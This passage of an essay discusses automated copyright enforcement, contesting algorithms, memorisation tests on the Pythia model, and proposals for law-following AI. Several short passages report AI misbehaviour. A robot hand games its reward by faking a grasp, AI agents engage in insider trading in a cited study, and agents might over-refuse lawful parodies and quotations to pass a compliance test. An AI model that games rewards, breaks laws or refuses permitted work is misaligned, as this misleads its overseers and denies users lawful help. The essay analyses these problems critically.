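Fisher's 45-second excerpt and Lenz's 29-second video would both exceed the 15-second limit. But each combined less than half of a song with other material, so each could go online once the uploader had flagged it. A rights holder could then complain, and the platform would have a week to decide. The videos would stay up in the meantime, unless a trusted rights holder used the emergency procedure in the last row.

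The 15-second limit is the kind of number Burk fears. Video makers may start cutting clips to 14 seconds, and people may come to believe that anything longer is illegal. The flag reduces this risk because it lets a user claim that a longer excerpt is legal without the software having to assess its purpose. Platforms must also suspend users who misuse the flag and rights holders who misuse the blocking procedures.

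There is little evidence that the act changed much in its first months. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, at four points between July and November 2021. They checked the documents for six duties under the act, such as flagging and a complaints procedure, and found only a few changes. Most of the changes concerned upload filters, and every platform except Twitter had already mentioned automated matching before the act took effect. A platform can change its software without rewriting its help pages, so the study is weak evidence of how many lawful uploads survived. The documents still matter, because a right to flag an upload is of limited use if the platform never tells people about it.

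### Algorithms that contest other algorithms

Elkin-Koren's own thinking had also moved on. Elkin-Koren (2020), in *Contesting algorithms*, argued that platforms' filters pursue a single goal, such as removing infringing material, and neglect competing values such as fair use. She proposed to set a second, public algorithm against them. Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), describe how it would work:

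1. The platform's filter marks an upload for removal.
2. A public system assesses the same upload, using norms from independent bodies such as civil society organisations or the courts.
3. If the two systems agree, the platform removes the upload.
4. If they disagree, the platform postpones the removal until a person resolves the conflict or a procedure compares the two scores.
5. Engineers update both systems with the result.

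The 2023 article covers all kinds of online speech. It begins with Manny Marotta, a history graduate who posts century-old events as if they were breaking news. In July 2021 he reported Adolf Hitler's 1921 election as Nazi party leader, with a photograph. Instagram removed the post and rejected his appeal. Unlike a court case, Instagram's process didn't allow arguments about the post's educational value and possible harm, or public discussion of the decision.

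Elkin-Koren now shares much of Burk's criticism. She and Perel write that automated filters do not weigh values and that a threshold for copied material hides a policy choice from the public. She still believes that only software can check other software at this scale, and she still wants it to learn from court decisions and send some cases to people. But she no longer aims for a single program whose error rate a court has approved. The newer design assumes that people will keep disagreeing and is meant to make their disagreements visible.

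It also answers Burk's question about who would build the software, since rights holders and platforms would not control the second opinion. That is an advantage over the 2017 plan, which relied on courts to restrain a program that rights holders had an interest in making strict.

At the rates used earlier, however, the two systems would disagree about 158,400 of every million removals, and most of those would not involve fair use. Someone must review them all, or a procedure must compare the scores automatically. The automatic method is cheaper, but it eliminates the public deliberation that was the reason for the design. Training both systems on the results of earlier conflicts could also make them too similar, and they might then disagree less only because they make the same mistakes.

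Waiting a few days to remove a copy may not harm the owner of an old song, but it could ruin the market for a live sports broadcast. Germany's emergency procedure addresses this problem, and a contesting system would need something similar. In the United States, lawmakers might also have to amend the DMCA, because a platform that postpones removal after a valid notice could lose its immunity.

### Separating public duties from private business

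In *Separation of Functions for AI*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) suggest a narrower design. A platform uses much the same data and software to target advertisements, recommend videos and remove illegal material. They want to separate removal, which resembles law enforcement, from the platform's commercial work. YouTube could keep Content ID for making deals with rights holders, but an independent tool would determine which uploads infringe copyright. YouTube could not remove an upload that the tool classified as lawful.

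The tool would run inside YouTube's own system, so the company would not have to hand over its data. It would be trained on judges' decisions, or on classifications made by reviewers at libraries and universities. The proposal builds on Elkin-Koren's 2017 idea of software that balances copyright against fair use, but puts an independent developer in charge of the software. Elkin-Koren and Perel would apply the tool only when a platform removes material because the law requires it, whereas a contesting algorithm could challenge every removal.

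They acknowledge that the tool might be less accurate because it would lack some of the platform's data about viewers and uploaders, and that it is unclear who would own what the tool learned from the platform's data. They also acknowledge that platforms would not install it voluntarily. YouTube, for example, could lose advertising income from fair uses that it now treats as claims. The proposal therefore depends on legislation.

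Such legislation could violate the First Amendment, which protects private companies' speech from government control. Elkin-Koren and Perel reply that contesting algorithms impose a procedure and do not favour any particular view. This reply is only partly convincing, because delaying a removal makes a platform carry material it wants to take down, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feeds as protected expression. The separate copyright tool is easier to defend, because a platform that removes a video to satisfy the law is not expressing its own opinion.

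Lawmakers would also have to decide who trains the public system. The 2023 article suggests civil society groups or the judiciary, and allows for several systems that reflect different values. A library association and a record industry body would probably train systems that assess fair use very differently. Comparing the results would show where the systems disagree, but a platform still needs one answer about each video, and whoever sets the rule for choosing between those results will have considerable power over what stays online.

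## Legal standards in language models and AI agents

Elkin-Koren designed her 2017 proposal for copies that people upload. Generative models add a different problem, because they can themselves produce something close to one of the millions of works they were trained on. Computer scientists have tried to define mathematically when such an output is safe. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024) argue that these definitions cannot substitute for copyright law. Roi Livni and Shay Moran, who co-wrote the paper, had helped propose one of the definitions in 2020.

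### Why a privacy guarantee is not copyright law

The definitions build on a familiar defence. A songwriter accused of copying may answer that she would have written the same tune without hearing the other song. Differential privacy, a concept from privacy research, turns that answer into a condition on a training algorithm, A. Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one item, such as a single song. For every possible event E, the algorithm must satisfy:

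P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^α × P(A(S′) ∈ E) + β

The same must hold with S and S′ swapped. Smaller values of α and β make the guarantee stricter. For example, let E be the event that training produces a model that infringes the song, and suppose E has a one-in-a-million chance when the song is not in the training set. With α = 1 and β = 0, adding the song can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million.

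A later definition, near access-freeness, applies to the outputs of a finished model. For each protected work c, the designer picks a "safe" model q_c, such as one trained without c. The finished model p meets the definition if p(z) ≤ e^α × q_c(z) for every output z and every protected work c. This means p may not be much more likely than any of the safe models to produce a given output.

Both definitions limit how much a single work may influence a model. Copyright law sets no such limit, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues point to cases in which courts allowed heavy borrowing. In *Baker v. Selden*, an author could draw on the charts and examples in a rival's book because they belonged to a bookkeeping method, which copyright does not protect. Universal could make a film that shared a plot with Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish and an Irish father quarrel and their children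 marry, because the court considered that plot an unprotected idea. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied protected words and music from "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court accepted that such a parody could be fair use. Either definition would tend to suppress the parody, because a model that has never encountered a song is very unlikely to produce a parody of it.

The definitions also permit some infringement. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 16 works that Andy Warhol made from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince, but not on the photograph itself. The model never had access to the photograph, so it passes the test for that work. Yet the pictures it generates may reproduce Goldsmith's lighting or composition and infringe her copyright, even if a court considers Warhol's works fair use.

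Designers could try to allow parody by letting the safe model for a song learn from the song and use it only in lawful ways, but the finished model has to stay close to the safe model for every work. Suppose that the song's safe model produces a certain parody once in a thousand outputs, while an unrelated novel's safe model, trained without the song, produces it once in a billion. With α = 1, the finished model may produce the parody at most 2.7 times in a billion outputs, so the novel's safe model blocks a parody that takes nothing from the novel. To avoid this, every safe model would have to learn from the song in much the same way, and someone would have to decide in advance which influences are lawful. That decision is a fair use judgment hidden in a design choice, which is what Burk warned about.

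Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use software to inform judges. A program could estimate how original part of a work is by measuring how much it differs from similar material in a large collection. Common elements would get less protection, so other people could borrow them more freely. This role is more modest than that of the 2017 program, whose score could determine whether a rights holder sent a notice. But someone still has to separate expression from fact. In *Nash v. CBS*, the court treated a writer's theory about the fate of the gangster John Dillinger as unprotected fact, so a television network could use it. A program that measures difference would probably rate the theory as highly original because it was so unusual.

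### Examining how a model learned

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, cite both the privacy paper and *Fair Use by Design*. They cite *Fair Use by Design* when suggesting that developers should make models "copyright safe by design", and they want courts to examine a model's design as well as its outputs. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so the right prompt can make it produce almost anything. A copied passage is therefore not enough to prove infringement. Outputs without copied passages do not rule out infringement either, because developers copy works when they assemble the training data.

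They define fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". A court would look at how the developer chose, filtered and weighted its datasets. Courts have considered design before. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, Google's decision to show small, low-resolution thumbnails instead of full-size pictures helped its fair use defence.

In a lawsuit, the copyright owner would first have to show that the developer had copied the work. The developer would then have to show that its choices did not add substantially to memorisation, because it has the data and the expertise. If it disclosed nothing, the court could presume infringement. If it offered a reasonable analysis, the owner would have to identify an unfair choice or a gap in the evidence. The judge would decide how much memorisation is acceptable, much as judges in the 2017 proposal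 would set an acceptable error rate.

Wei and colleagues examined Pythia, an open-source language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to show that developers could produce such evidence. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which combines 22 datasets. The Pile's creators repeated some high-quality datasets, such as Wikipedia, up to three times and held back a random selection of documents for testing. Because the selection was random, comparing the held-back documents with those the model was trained on works like a randomized clinical trial.

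The researchers sampled up to 1,000 documents per dataset from each group and measured memorisation in four ways. Two measured how predictable a text was to the model, either overall or in its least predictable words. For the other two, the researchers gave the model 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and checked how many of the next 10 it predicted correctly, and whether it predicted all 10. Documents that Pythia was trained on scored almost the same as those it was not, even when they had been included in training several times.

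The result matters for the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft, in which the newspaper alleges that its articles received extra weight in training. Extra weight does not prove extra memorisation. But the result comes from one model trained with little repetition, and an average over 1,000 documents can hide a few memorised ones, which are those a copyright owner would sue over.

Many authors sue as a group, so Wei and colleagues also asked what would happen if a developer left out a whole dataset. Retraining the model without each dataset would have cost too much, so they counted how many similar passages a typical passage from each dataset had in a sample of the Pile, and related the logarithm of that count to how well Pythia predicted the text. Suppose a passage has 100 similar passages. If 90 come from its own dataset, removing the dataset leaves 10, and the predicted change is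 proportional to ln(100/10), or about 2.3. If only 10 do, the change is proportional to ln(100/90), or about 0.1.

For most datasets, the predicted change was small. The exceptions included FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts whose neighbours came mainly from FreeLaw itself. The estimate is based on 22 data points and shows only a correlation, so it is mainly useful for choosing which experiments to run. All these measures also count memorised facts and other unprotected material, so the researchers treat them as upper bounds. A court that limited total memorisation would repeat the mistake that Elkin-Koren and colleagues found in the privacy definitions.

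### Standards for situations nobody foresaw

Other researchers want AI systems to draw on law as a whole. John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) starts from the problem that engineers cannot list the right action for every situation. They instead train a system with a reward, a score for good behaviour, but the score always leaves something out. In one experiment, engineers rewarded a robot hand when a person watching through a camera judged that it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

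Nay compares a reward to a contract because the people who write either one cannot foresee everything. The law therefore supplements a contract's terms with standards such as reasonableness. A duty to drive reasonably, for example, allows for a rush to hospital that a speed limit would forbid. He likens a rule to an if-then statement in code, which needs no training data but fails in unforeseen cases. A standard is more like what a model learns from many examples, which courts have published. Elkin-Koren preferred machine learning to hand-written rules for a similar reason.

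Fiduciary duty is one standard Nay would apply to AI. It requires someone who acts for another person to put that person's interests first. No list could cover all the advice an investment adviser might give, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission defends a broad standard because it leaves advisers flexibility. Nay would require an automated adviser to show in simulations that it acts in line with the duty before anyone uses it. Running millions of simulated cases would cost much less than testing human professionals the same way. But someone has to judge the adviser's answers, and courts have ruled on only a fraction of the situations an adviser meets. Nay would ask legal experts about the rest, so the results would depend partly on which experts he asked.

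### Law-following AI and legal alignment

In 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on law and AI, described a related goal, which he called law-following AI. According to his definition, as quoted by Nay, such an AI rigorously complies with a defined set of human laws, interprets them by legal methods, and assumes that they apply to it as they would to a human. This assumption lets designers use existing law without making AI systems legal persons, but it works badly where the law depends on a state of mind. For example, the DMCA requires a good-faith belief, and *Lenz* left open whether a program can satisfy that requirement.

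O'Keefe is also a co-author of a survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Legal alignment is research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The authors argue that democratic law is more legitimate than the guidelines AI companies write for their own models, because legislatures and courts work in public and have to give reasons. They describe three pathways:

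1. Legal rules can determine what a system should do. For example, a coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright.
2. Legal interpretation can clarify vague instructions. A system told to "respect privacy" might receive a request to unmask an anonymous account. It would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction.
3. Legal relationships can be a model for how AI systems work with people. An assistant that handles money would stay within the authority its user gave it, as agency law requires of human agents, and would ask when the limits were unclear.

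Designers who want a system to comply with legal rules have to make several decisions. The table applies them to William Fisher's copyright lecture.

| Decision | Options in the survey | Effect on Fisher's lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, deployer or user is | US law weighs four factors, while German law looks for a listed exception such as quotation |
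| Area of law | Private law, such as tort and property, or public law, such as criminal and constitutional law | Copyright law may allow the clip even if the platform's contract does not |
| Interpretive method | The plain meaning of the text, or the purpose behind it | A reading based on copyright's purpose of spreading knowledge would favour a lecture |
| Level of assurance | A probability of compliance, or a formal guarantee | A program can estimate a probability, but a guarantee would require an exact definition of fair use |

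Kolt and colleagues leave these decisions open but want companies to disclose them. They also treat legal compliance as a minimum, because the law does not address many moral questions and some laws are unjust. Perfect obedience can also do harm, because lawmakers write many laws expecting incomplete enforcement. Copyright owners, for instance, tolerate many small infringements that a perfectly obedient system would refuse to commit.

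### Differences from the 2017 proposal

Kolt and colleagues do not cite Elkin-Koren, so the similarity between their survey and her proposal is not evidence of influence. Her program would have encoded one doctrine, and a court could have compared its results with several hundred fair use rulings. An agent that follows the law in general must first work out which laws apply, and no court could test it on all of them. But it can use more context than her program could. For example, an agent that helps Fisher prepare his lecture has his instructions, which are evidence of his purpose.

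Both Elkin-Koren's and Nay's proposals leave the final decision to courts. Nay writes that humans should always make the law, and that even an AI with legal skills beyond any lawyer's should turn to a court or regulator for a final ruling. But the AI applies the standard by itself every time it acts, and many disputes would never reach a court or regulator. Elkin-Koren and Perel built contestation by design around removals, such as the removal of an uploader's video. It would need a different trigger for AI assistants, because a court has nothing to review when an assistant declines to write a lawful parody.

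Elkin-Koren wanted to test a program by comparing its decisions with those of courts, whereas Nay proposes tests of legal understanding that become harder as AI improves. In one contract-review test he cites, researchers set each model to find 80 percent of the relevant clauses. Only 8.2 percent of the clauses a 2018 model flagged were relevant, compared with 44 percent for a 2021 model. Today's models are far more capable, but a model can understand a law and still break it. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. They say that the evaluation of legal compliance is a new field and that several existing benchmarks cover narrow areas such as European data protection law. They want tests that record what agents do as well as what they write, and that compare agents with people doing the same tasks.

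Because an agent may act differently each time, such tests need many runs. If an agent breaks a law once in 1,000 tasks, 100 trial runs will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. In a day of a million tasks, the same agent would break the law about 1,000 times.

For copyright, Kolt and colleagues suggest checking whether a coding agent fills a website with protected material and whether it seeks permission. Their example covers licences and permission but leaves out fair use. An agent could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every unlicensed quotation and parody. A better test would include lawful unlicensed uses and count refusing them as an error.
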